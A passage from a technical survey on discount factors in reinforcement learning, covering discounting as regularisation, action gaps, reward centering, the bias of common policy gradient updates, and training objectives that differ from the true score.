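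The formula is too loose to be useful for choosing gamma. With an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.9, the first term alone is 90, while no policy can have a return above 100. The theorem also assumes that the evaluation discount is below 1 and that the agent plans with a model. DQN and PPO don't build a model, but they can also overfit to chance patterns in limited experience, so the same argument plausibly applies to them.

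### Discounting as a penalty on large predictions

*Regularisation* means changing training so that a model is less likely to fit accidental patterns in its data. A common method is to add a penalty to the loss for large weights or large predictions. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several value-learning methods, lowering gamma is equivalent to adding such a penalty.

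A short calculation shows how this can work. One-step value learning changes the prediction $V(s)$ in proportion to the gap between the target and the prediction. Start with a high discount $\gamma_{\text{high}}$ and add a penalty on the square of the prediction, with strength $\lambda$. The penalty subtracts $\lambda V(s)$ from the gap:

$$r + \gamma_{\text{high}} V(s') - V(s) - \lambda V(s) = (1+\lambda)\left[\frac{r}{1+\lambda} + \frac{\gamma_{\text{high}}}{1+\lambda} V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

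The expression in square brackets is the ordinary gap with a lower discount, $\gamma_{\text{high}}/(1+\lambda)$, and every reward divided by $1+\lambda$. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. A penalty of about 0.042 at a discount of 0.99 therefore has the same effect as a discount of 0.95, apart from the scale of the rewards and the learning rate.

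Amit and colleagues compared lower discounts with a standard penalty on the size of the weights, in small tasks and on simulated robots. The benefit of the regularisation depended strongly on how much data there was, which states it covered, and how quickly the agent moved between parts of the task. One training discount is therefore unlikely to suit every task, even among tasks with the same score and episode length.

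### Uneven differences between actions

A very low gamma can hurt an agent even when discounting doesn't change the best policy, so these explanations don't justify making gamma as low as possible in such cases. In a maze with one reward at the exit and no randomness, every gamma between 0 and 1 makes the shortest route best, but agents with a very low gamma still often do badly on tasks like this.

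*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) investigates why low discount factors fail. Van Seijen and colleagues separated the effects of gamma experimentally and concluded that the main problem was how much the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, varies from state to state. Researchers had commonly thought the problem was that low discount factors made the gap too small.

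Suppose the exit is worth 1 point and a wrong turn adds two steps. The action gap $d$ steps from the exit is then $\gamma^d - \gamma^{d+2}$:

| Discount factor | Gap 5 steps from the exit | Gap 50 steps from the exit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.112 | 0.00098 | 115 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 1.6 |

Near the exit, the lower discount produces the larger gap. Far from the exit, the same discount makes the gap so small that a network accurate enough to choose correctly in the last few steps could still choose wrongly at the start.

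Van Seijen and colleagues' remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. The logarithms of $\gamma^d$ and $\gamma^{d+2}$ differ by $-2\ln\gamma$, which is 0.21 at any distance from the exit when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the method learns separate values for positive and negative rewards. They showed that it let agents with neural networks learn with lower discount factors than they otherwise could, but it can't help if the low discount factor has changed which policy is best.

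### When a short horizon lowers the score

Li and colleagues designed their long-horizon tasks so that this would matter. In PointTSP, named after the travelling salesman problem, a simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. TimedTSP adds a deadline to each zone, and missing one ends the episode. In ColourMatch, the robot changes the colour of a zone by visiting it, and must make all six zones match. The layout changes in every episode, and the robot gets frequent rewards, so it can make progress without a special exploration method.

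Li and colleagues trained ordinary PPO with discounts of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. As usual, the lower discounts gave higher undiscounted scores on all three tasks, especially on TimedTSP. They then changed the critic to predict the spread of the return as well as its average. Where the critic predicts a wide spread, it adjusts its prediction in smaller steps. With this change, PPO with a discount of 1 did about as well as discounted PPO or better on every task.

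They also tested an agent with two levels. The upper level chose which zone to visit next and trained without discounting, while the lower level learned to steer there. The table gives the average discounted and undiscounted returns over 500 episodes:

| Agent | PointTSP, gamma 0.99 | PointTSP, undiscounted | TimedTSP, gamma 0.99 | TimedTSP, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained at 0.99 | 1.13 | 23.48 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
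| PPO with predicted spread, trained at 1 | 0.66 | 23.36 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Two-level agent | 0.81 | 24.24 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

On TimedTSP, PPO trained with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest discounted return but the lowest score, because it had learned the discounted task well and that task differed from the one being scored. On one difficult map, two zones were about to reach their deadlines. Every run of the modified PPO without discounting went to those zones first. The agent trained at 0.99 always went to the nearest zone, and most of its runs soon failed. On PointTSP, this agent often left outlying zones until the end and finished later than the two-level agent.

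On ColourMatch, the two-level agent beat discounted PPO on both measures, but its results don't isolate the effect of discounting, because Li and colleagues gave it zones as ready-made targets. Comparing the two versions of PPO is more informative. Ordinary PPO needed a low discount factor to learn well, but this limited how well it could do on TimedTSP. Still, PPO with a discount factor of 0.99 generally learned from less experience than the modified version with a factor of 1.

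### Freeway, where speed matters

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road as many times as possible before time runs out. *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (Long, Blair and van Hoof, 2022) found that stronger discounting significantly raised the final score. Long and colleagues suggest that with weak discounting, the agent kept repeating the first route it found across the road, however slow. Stronger discounting pushed it towards shorter routes. Their agent stores past situations and predicts returns from the most similar ones, so it may not behave like an agent with a deep network.

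Fast crossings also raise the undiscounted score, so discounting probably helped by making the value of speed easier to learn. Suppose a game lasts 2,000 steps and a good crossing takes 60. The agent can cross 33 times with 20 steps to spare. A single 20-step detour then doesn't change the score, and a second one loses a point at the end of the game. With a gamma of 0.99, every 20-step detour reduces the value of all later rewards by 18%, so the agent gets a clear signal to hurry long before the lost time reduces its score.

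Long and colleagues found that a discount of 0.99 worked best across the 26 games they used for tuning. They attribute this to games ending early, because their agent had only 100,000 steps of experience and rarely became good enough to survive for long. If they are right, the best discount may rise as an agent improves.

### A task where discounts near 1 worked better

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where agents usually did worse when trained with a short horizon. The agents controlled a genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions by repeatedly changing and combining candidates. The algorithm had to find a hidden string of bits, and the only feedback on each candidate was the number of correct bits. At each step, the agent chose how many new candidates to try, aiming to find the string in as few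 tries as possible.

The basic reward was the increase in correct bits minus the number of tries. The total increase depends only on where the search starts, so the undiscounted total reward is highest for the policy with the fewest tries. A good policy derived from theory needed about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 steps for 100 bits. Nguyen and colleagues therefore expected the usual gamma of 0.99, with its 100-step horizon, to become a problem on the larger tasks.

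They tested PPO and DDQN, a version of DQN that uses one copy of the network to choose the next action and another to value it. These are the average numbers of tries per bit for 300 bits, where lower is better:

| Training discount | DDQN, basic reward | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.12 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.04 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 7.84 |
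| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.19 |

The theory-derived policy needed 6.30 tries per bit. With the basic reward, DDQN beat it only at discounts of 0.9998 and 1. When Nguyen and colleagues divided the rewards by the number of bits, DDQN was most robust at those two discounts on three of the four problem sizes. These figures are for the best policies found during training, which remained fairly unstable at high discounts.

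The pattern reversed when Nguyen and colleagues added a negative constant to every reward, and 0.99 was the best discount at every size. They added the constant to encourage exploration. It makes an untrained network's predictions too optimistic, so actions that the agent has rarely tried look attractive.

They suspect that high discounts failed here because the constant added to every reward can shift the predictions by up to its own size divided by $1-\gamma$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their measurements only partly support this. The gradients became very large at first and then settled, but the same happened at a discount of 0.99, where the agent learned well. Another possible cause is that the constant changes an episodic task. With a discount of 1, the agent loses the constant at every step, so it has a reason to finish in fewer steps even if each step takes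 more tries. With a discount of 0.99, the total penalty can't exceed 100 times the constant.

PPO gained much less from a long horizon. With scaled rewards, higher discounts helped somewhat on problems of up to 200 bits but not on those of 300, and with the basic reward they made little difference. The variance of the return stayed at around 20 with a discount of 0.99 but grew exponentially with the length of the episode at a discount of 1. Nguyen and colleagues tried Li and colleagues' modified critic, but it didn't seem to help. Automatic tuning of PPO's settings gave a discount of 0.986, which made learning more stable but did not produce better policies on the larger problems. The right training discount therefore depends on the algorithm and the form of the reward as well as the length of the task.

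### Changing the discount during training

One way to get the benefits of both horizons is to start with a low discount factor and raise it during training. *OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, 2018) announced a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 with a large-scale version of PPO. OpenAI raised gamma from 0.998 to 0.9997. A reward lost half its weight after 46 seconds of play at the first value and after five minutes at the second. The system beat the world champions in 2019, which shows that PPO can train with a very long horizon if it has enough data. But the schedule was one of many design choices, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

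A fixed schedule requires someone to decide how fast to raise gamma. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) has the algorithm learn gamma instead. The algorithm updates the policy using the current gamma, then uses fresh experience to measure how well the updated policy does on a second, fixed objective. It calculates how a slightly different gamma would have changed that result and adjusts gamma accordingly. On 57 Atari games, the method achieved the best results of its time for 200 million frames of training.

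*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) points out a limitation of this approach. The second objective is itself a discounted return, for example with a gamma of 0.99. The method can find a gamma that helps the agent learn, but it still selects for that return. If the policy with the highest discounted return doesn't have the highest true score, learning gamma this way doesn't correct the mistake.

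Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) learns a family of policies with different discounts and different amounts of exploration. Before each episode, it chooses one, favouring policies with high recent undiscounted scores while still trying the others. It was the first agent to score above the human reference on all 57 games.

In Skiing, the player skis down a slope between pairs of flags. Each missed gate adds a time penalty, which the agent receives only at the end of the run, so the choice of discount factor matters. If the agent misses a gate 600 actions before the finish, a gamma of 0.99 reduces the penalty to 0.24% of its full value, while a gamma of 0.999 reduces it to 55%. With a gamma of 0.99, the agent has almost no reason to steer through the early gates. Raising gamma for every game could harm learning in games such as Freeway, but Agent57 can use a long horizon for Skiing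 and a shorter one elsewhere.

Long and colleagues' agent, which used a discount of 0.99 throughout, scored about −30,700 on Skiing after a million steps, worse than both random play (about −17,100) and the human reference (about −4,300). The discount may have contributed to this failure, but the agent also had little data and very simple features. Agent57's approach also requires a lot of data, which Long and colleagues estimate at about 57 years of real-time play per game.

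### Changing the rewards

Tessler and Mannor kept the low discount and changed the rewards to compensate for it. Their simplest example has two steps. Going left earns 0.5 points on each step, while going right earns nothing on the first and 2 points on the second. Going right has the higher total, but with a gamma of 0.2, the discounted total is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right.

Dividing each reward by the weight discounting gives it solves the problem. The second-step rewards become 2.5 and 10, so the discounted returns match the undiscounted totals of 1 and 2. This proves that suitable rewards exist for any gamma above 0, but the division would be a poor method for long episodes. At step 1,000 with a gamma of 0.99, it multiplies the reward by about 23,000, which brings back all the noise that discounting removed.

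*Reward tweaking* therefore uses a second network to learn new rewards. Training compares pairs of stretches from past episodes and adjusts the new rewards so that the stretch with the higher undiscounted total of real rewards also has the higher discounted return. The agent trains on the new rewards, but the researchers still judge it by the real ones. Yin and colleagues later used a similar ranking of stored episodes.

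Tessler and Mannor tested reward tweaking on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They used TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, and five runs per discount factor. Without reward tweaking, the score was highest at a discount factor of about 0.99, where it averaged about 3,200. It fell at lower discount factors because the agent didn't plan far enough ahead, and at higher ones because training became unstable. Reward tweaking raised the average at 0.99 to about 3,400 and also helped at lower discount factors. It did not fix the instability above 0.99, and it needed much more computation. The 6% gain at 0.99 is modest for five runs on one robot.

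Some methods avoid discounting. Tessler and Mannor mention evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the policy, run whole episodes, and keep moving the policy in the direction that raises the total reward. They optimise the score directly, but usually need far more experience because they learn only from complete evaluations of each changed policy.

### Subtracting the average reward

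For continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues proposed a simpler change in *Reward Centering*: subtract the average reward from every reward and then discount as usual. The target for value learning becomes

$$\text{target} = r - \bar R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

With a gamma of 1, this is the target of Wan and colleagues' Differential Q-learning.

The method works because most of a discounted value is the same in every state. If an agent averages $\bar r$ points per step, each value contains a constant of $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which says nothing about which action is better. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B pays 3 points and the other moves pay nothing. The average is 1 point per step:

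| Discount factor | Ordinary values of A, B, C | Values after centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the ordinary values about ten times larger but hardly changes the differences between states. As in the two-loop task, small differences between large values are hard to pick out. Centering leaves only the differences.

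Naik and colleagues tested centering on the queueing task that Wan and colleagues had used. Ordinary Q-learning, the value-learning method on which DQN builds, did worse when the discount was close to 1. With centering, it did not get worse, and it matched or beat the ordinary version at every discount. At a discount of 0.999, the typical size of the learned values was 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it.

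They found similar results when an agent had to push a puck towards moving targets or balance a pendulum. In a game of catching falling fruit, the ordinary method worked well at high discount factors with one form of input, but it did much worse when they subtracted 2 from every reward. Centering removed this sensitivity because the estimated average reward also falls by 2.

Centering also makes it easier to raise gamma during training. In the three-state loop, an agent trained at 0.9 has a centered value of 1.07 for state A and an estimated average of 1. To estimate the ordinary value at a gamma of 0.99, it can add 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, and get 101.07, close to the true value of 101.01. An agent without centering would have to raise its prediction from 11 to 101 through further learning. Centering would therefore suit the changing discounts that Naik and colleagues suggest, which start low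 early in training and rise as the agent's predictions improve.

The method doesn't carry over directly to episodic tasks such as Atari games. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0 and removes the incentive to reach the goal.

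## What does the usual policy gradient update optimise?

The gradient of the discounted return contains two discounts, and most policy gradient software applies only one of them. The resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective, including the discounted return and the score. It still trains good agents on many tasks, but in some small examples it leads to the worst policy available.

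### The two discounts

Write $J_\gamma$ for the expected discounted return from the start of an episode and $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network. The gradient is

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more likely. $Q_\gamma$ is the expected discounted return after that action, so the update gives more weight to better actions.

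The inner discount, which is part of $Q_\gamma$, shrinks each reward according to how long after the action it arrives. The outer discount, $\gamma^t$, shrinks the whole term according to how late in the episode the agent acts. The formula needs both because $J_\gamma$ discounts rewards from the start of the episode. A reward that arrives 30 steps after an action at step 200 is 230 steps from the start, so its discount is $\gamma^{230} = \gamma^{200} \times \gamma^{30}$.

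Common implementations keep the inner discount and drop the outer one:

$$F_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

With a gamma of 0.99, the exact gradient weights a decision at step 500 less than 1% as much as the first decision, whereas the usual update weights them equally.

*Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers drop the outer discount factor because performance is poor if they keep it or set gamma to 1. In *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Thomas (2014) derived algorithms that restore the factor, but advised against using them unless maximising the discounted return was absolutely critical. The algorithms' updates quickly decay towards zero, so they learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

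The usual update does not exactly follow the gradient of either the score or the discounted return. For the score, the exact gradient has $\gamma = 1$ in both the outer factor $\gamma^t$ and the inner discount, so leaving out $\gamma^t$ is correct and the inner discount causes the bias. For the discounted return, the inner discount is correct and leaving out $\gamma^t$ causes the bias.

### A two-state counterexample

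In general, the usual update is not the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas (2020) proved this in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, answering a question Thomas had left open. They corrected and clarified some of the paper's mathematical statements in October 2026, but the main result and the original counterexamples still stand.

Their proof uses a task with two decisions. In the first state, the agent can continue to the second state or end the episode, and neither choice pays anything. In the second state, one action pays 1 point and the other pays nothing, and the episode ends either way. The policy has a separate parameter for each state, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The probability of continuing is $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and the probability of taking the point is $\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The usual update changes the two parameters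 in proportion to

$$F_1 = \gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. $F_1$ contains a gamma because the point arrives one step after the decision to continue. In the exact gradient, $F_2$ would also contain a gamma, because the agent makes its second decision one step into the episode.

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ came from the same smooth function, differentiating $F_1$ by $\theta_2$ would give the same result as differentiating $F_2$ by $\theta_1$. Instead,

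$$\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial \theta_1} - \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial \theta_2} = (1-\gamma)\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2)$$

The slopes are always positive, so the difference is positive for every gamma below 1. No function has this update as its gradient, even within a small range of parameter values.

We can also see the problem by adding up the update as the parameters change. If the update were a gradient, the total would equal the rise in the objective, whichever path the parameters took. With a gamma of 0.9, raising both probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a total of 0.588 if the probability of continuing rises first and 0.552 if the probability of taking the point rises first. With a gamma of 1, both paths give 0.6, equal to the rise in the expected score.

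When gamma is 1, the usual update is always the gradient of the score. At lower values of gamma, it can still be a true gradient in particular tasks. In a one-step episode, for example, the only decision comes at step 0, where the outer discount is 1 whatever the value of gamma.

An update can also work without being a gradient. In the two-state task, $F_1$ and $F_2$ are always positive, so the agent still learns to continue and take the point. Nota and Thomas mention that one-step value learning isn't generally a gradient method either. Under standard conditions, it still converges to a reasonable answer when it evaluates a fixed policy using a weighted sum of fixed features.

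### Two examples of bad convergence

Nota and Thomas therefore asked what policy the update ends with. They assumed exact expected updates, with no sampling noise, and required only that the final policy not be the worst one under both the discounted return and the score.

In one example, the agent chooses between 1 point immediately and 2 points on the third step, with a gamma of 0.5. Let $p$ be the probability of taking the immediate point. The discounted return is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p$, the score is $2 - p$, and the usual update is $\tfrac12 p(1-p)$. The update is positive until $p$ reaches 1, so $p$ rises towards 1, where the discounted return is highest and the score is lowest.

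The only decision that matters in this task comes at step 0, so the missing outer discount has no effect and the usual update equals the exact gradient of the discounted return. The problem is that the agent discounts later rewards too heavily, which any gamma above about 0.71 would fix.

The other example does depend on the missing factor. Each episode has three steps, and the agent has only one parameter, so it must choose action X with the same probability $p$ in every state. The reward on the third step depends on the action at the second:

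| Policy | First step | Second step | Third step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always Y | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

Gamma is 0, so only the immediate reward counts in $Q_\gamma$. At the first step, X's reward is 2 points higher than Y's, which adds $2p(1-p)$ to the update. At the second step, X's reward is 4 points lower, which adds $-4p(1-p)$. The total is $-2p(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the updates drive $p$ towards 0. The discounted return, $2p-1$, therefore falls towards −1, and the score, $198p-99$, falls towards −99. Both limits are the lowest values any policy can achieve.

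Using the same discount in both places would have led the agent to the best policy. With a discount of 0 in both, the second step has no weight and the gradient is $2p(1-p)$. With a discount of 1 in both, the gradient is $198p(1-p)$. Both updates raise $p$. The usual update gives the second decision full weight but leaves out the 100 points that depend on it.

Few researchers would train with a gamma of 0, and in this task any gamma above 0.01 reverses the result. But Nota and Thomas point out that longer tasks can fail in the same way at ordinary values of gamma. Suppose gamma is 0.99, the second decision comes 100 steps after the first, and the gain or loss of 100 points comes 500 steps after that. The two contributions are then $2p(1-p)$ and about $-2.7p(1-p)$, so $p$ still falls to 0. The exact discounted gradient multiplies the second contribution by 0.37, which makes the total positive.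 As before, always choosing Y gives the lowest discounted return and the lowest score of any policy this agent can follow.

Nota and Thomas defend the single parameter, which may look contrived, by arguing that agents often have to share behaviour between states, either because two states look the same or because one network controls every action. The failure could therefore happen in real training, but we can't tell from the example how common it is.

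### What the algorithm papers claimed

Nota and Thomas also examined how researchers described their updates. They read the papers that introduced each policy gradient algorithm in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. The algorithms were A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. All eight leave out the outer discount, and only one of the papers mentions the omission.

The A3C and ACKTR papers wrongly present expressions without the outer discount as the gradient of the discounted return or an unbiased estimate of it. The SAC paper claims that such updates optimise average reward and cites Thomas, who proved this only under a special condition. Two more papers give the exact formula but then use a different update without explaining the connection. Nota and Thomas considered the wording of a sixth paper misleading but not strictly false.

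The counterexamples don't apply directly to every one of the eight algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn from stored steps that earlier policies collected. PPO and TRPO build a surrogate objective from a fixed batch of data, and that objective has a gradient. The theorem concerns the expected update as the policy, and therefore the data, changes.

### Part of the gradient of the score

Tang and colleagues give a more favourable description of the usual update. They start by writing the score as a mixture of discounted returns from the states along an episode:

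$$J_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[V_\gamma(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1} V_\gamma(s_t)\Big]$$

$V_\gamma(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term includes 13% of a reward received at step 200 and the sum includes the other 87%, so the reward counts in full.

Changing the policy changes this total by changing both the value of each state and which states the agent reaches. Tang and colleagues proved that the usual update is exactly the part of the gradient that comes from the values, with the mix of states held fixed. They call it a partial gradient of the score. Their proof assumes that the state determines when an episode ends, so a task with a time limit needs a clock in the agent's input.

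The missing part matters in the example with the 100-point reward because, without it, the usual update gives X no credit at the second step for leading to the state with that reward. Estimating the missing part requires adding up state values over the rest of the episode with little or no discounting, which brings back the difficulty that led researchers to discount.

Thomas had found a similar split for continuing tasks. The identity that links average reward to discounted values weights each state by $d_\pi(s)$, the share of time the agent spends there, so the gradient has two parts:

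$$\nabla \bar r = (1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, \nabla v_\pi^\gamma(s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_s v_\pi^\gamma(s)\, \nabla d_\pi(s)$$

The usual update follows the first sum. It matches the gradient of average reward if the second sum is zero, for example when the agent's actions don't affect which states it visits. Thomas proved this for *natural* actor-critics, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than by how much it changes the weights.

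That condition fails in the two-loop task, where the agent's choice determines which states it visits. With a gamma of 0.8, the usual update makes going left more likely, just as greedy value learning does.

Thomas also gave an example where leaving out the outer discount helps. An agent moves from position 0 to position 1 in steps of 0.01, regardless of its actions. On each step it loses the squared difference between its action and its position. The policy's only parameter is the average action, and a value of about 0.5 maximises the score. The value that maximises the discounted return is about 0.45 with a gamma of 0.995 and only 0.01 with a gamma of 0.5, because discounting gives early positions more weight. Algorithms with the outer discount moved to these lower values, while those without it stayed near 0.5. The inner discount does no harm here because actions affect only the immediate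 reward.

### Between the exact and the usual update

Thomas and colleagues tried to fix the update by choosing a new objective and deriving its full gradient. Their objective averages the discounted return over all the states in an episode, however late they occur. The gradient also credits earlier actions for the value of the states they lead to. With a gamma of 0, the objective ranks policies in the same order as the score, so following its gradient would lead to the 99-point policy in the three-step example. However, they got the method to work only with simple algorithms, and they acknowledge that in some tasks the objective itself favours unreasonable behaviour.

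Tang and colleagues instead constructed a series of objectives between two discount factors, $\gamma$ and a higher $\gamma'$. The series starts with the ordinary discounted return. The next objective adds a correction based on the values of later states:

$$V_\gamma(s_0) + (\gamma'-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}V_\gamma(s_t)\Big]$$

Further terms repeat the correction and bring the objective closer to the return at $\gamma'$. For discounts of 0.99 and 0.999, each term multiplies the upper bound on the remaining error by 0.9, so reducing the bound by 90% takes 22 terms. Estimates of these terms are noisy, so adding more does not always help.

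They applied the same idea to the outer discount, which gives weights between $\gamma^t$ and $(\gamma')^t$. Their experiments used 100 terms and a $\gamma'$ of 0.999, which makes the weights almost equal to $0.999^t$ over a 1,000-step episode:

| Update | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, gamma 0.99 | 100% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| Tang and colleagues' weights | 100% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
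| Usual update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On simulated robots, PPO with these weights generally scored higher than ordinary PPO. Tang and colleagues suggest that decisions close to the time limit deserve less weight because they have little effect on the total. Giving the agent a clock also often helped, but the results were less stable. In a separate test, they left the outer weights alone and mixed 1% of the corrected value estimate into the usual one. This generally improved learning, whereas raising gamma to 0.999 usually made it worse. They ran each setting only five times, and the 1% share needed careful tuning.

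### When the discounted return is the real goal

The outer discount should matter most when the goal is to maximise discounted return. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PPO on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, using several discount factors for each. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that included $\gamma^t$, and judged both by discounted return. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of robot and discount factor, although its update was the wrong one for maximising discounted return.

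Their explanation is that later steps help the network learn useful features. The exact update weights each step by $\gamma^t$. Ordinary PPO gives every step a weight of 1, which adds an extra $1-\gamma^t$. To isolate the effect of this extra weight, they built a network with two policies on top of shared lower layers. One policy controlled the robot and trained with weights of $\gamma^t$. The other trained with weights of $1-\gamma^t$ and never chose an action, although the researchers periodically reset it to match the first. The extra training could therefore affect the robot's behaviour only through the shared layers.

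This network improved on the exact update in all eight combinations where ordinary PPO had done better, and roughly matched ordinary PPO by the end of training in five of them. Better features therefore seem to account for much of ordinary PPO's advantage. The improvement was unclear for Ant at discounts of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.9, where Zhang and colleagues suspect the controlling policy learned too slowly.

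They then designed tasks where the later steps would mislead the agent, by reversing the sign of every reward once $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this happens after 59 steps of an episode that can last 1,000. The later steps hardly affect the discounted return, but they reward the opposite behaviour. The exact update beat ordinary PPO by a large margin in 10 of 12 combinations, and the network with two policies did about as well as the exact update.

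These results don't show that the exact update would produce a higher score. After the change of sign, most of an episode's undiscounted reward can come from the later steps, to which the exact update gives almost no weight. An agent that learned those steps well could get a good score despite a poor discounted return.

### Convergence and speed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, show that the usual update still finds the best discounted policy under certain conditions. Each state must have its own policy parameters and some chance of being the starting state. Episodes must always end or, in a continuing task, the agent must be able to reach every state under any policy. With exact expected updates, the discounted return then converges to its highest possible value. Nota and Thomas's three-step example is consistent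 with this result because its states share a parameter.

The usual update can be faster than the exact one. Let $d_\gamma(s)$ be the share of weight that the exact gradient gives to state $s$ under the best policy, and $d(s)$ the share of actual visits. If each state has a single best action and both methods use the same step size, the ratio of the usual update's remaining error to the exact update's approaches the average of $d_\gamma(s)/d(s)$ over all states. Suppose there are two states, with $d_\gamma$ equal to 10% and 90% and $d$ equal to 40% and 60%. The ratio is then (0.25 + 1.5)/2, or 0.875, so the usual update ends up with a smaller error. If $d_\gamma$ is 50% for each state and $d$ is 20% and 80%, the ratio is about 1.56 and the usual update is slower.

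Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on two small grid tasks and on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm. The usual update often learned faster at the lower discounts, though on one grid the exact update sometimes improved faster at first. They measured discounted returns, so faster learning doesn't necessarily mean a higher score.

For policies that share parameters, Wang and colleagues proved that the mismatch between the two updates disappears as gamma approaches 1. In episodic tasks, their upper bound on the difference between the two sets of state shares is at least $2L(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is the expected episode length. The difference can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when episodes are shorter on average than the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With 1,000-step episodes and a gamma of 0.99, which are common settings for simulated robots,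 the bound is at least 20, too large to be informative.

The mismatch disappears when gamma is exactly 1, but most convergence proofs for policy gradient methods assume a gamma below 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) extends the theory to the undiscounted case, which recent work on training language models uses.

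## When is a different training objective a useful tool, and when is it a misspecification?

Agents often reach a higher true score when they train on a different objective, such as a return discounted at 0.99. Some researchers treat this as normal and look for the training objective that suits a given agent. Others study what happens when agents maximise the wrong objective, and have found cases where a small error in the objective leads to the worst possible behaviour. Whether a different objective is a useful tool or a misspecification depends on the agent as well as the objective.

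### Choosing an objective for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the designer's measure of success from the reward that the agent trains on. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward function that makes a particular agent do best by the designer's measure:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } R\big]$$

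Here $h$ is the history of everything that happens to the agent, $F(h)$ is the designer's measure, such as the score, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. The designer's own reward can be in $\mathcal{R}$ without being the best candidate.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explained in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* why changing the reward can help. An agent that could always find the best policy would gain nothing from a different reward, but one that plans only a few steps ahead, or has a poor model of the task, may do better with a reward that makes up for its limits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such reward functions often reward useful intermediate steps as well as the final goal, because this speeds up learning. Biologists explain in a similar way why animals enjoy food and play, which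 are only indirectly related to passing on genes.

An invented example shows how this works. A robot stands at one end of a corridor. It can leave at once for 1 point, or make four moves to the right to reach a prize of 10 points. Either choice ends the episode. Before every move, the robot adds up the rewards of each possible plan over a fixed number of steps and starts on the best one, choosing the shorter plan if two are equal. The designer considers adding 2 points for every move to the right. The table shows the resulting score, which counts only the task's own points:

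| Steps the robot looks ahead | Score with the task's rewards | Score with the altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 0 |

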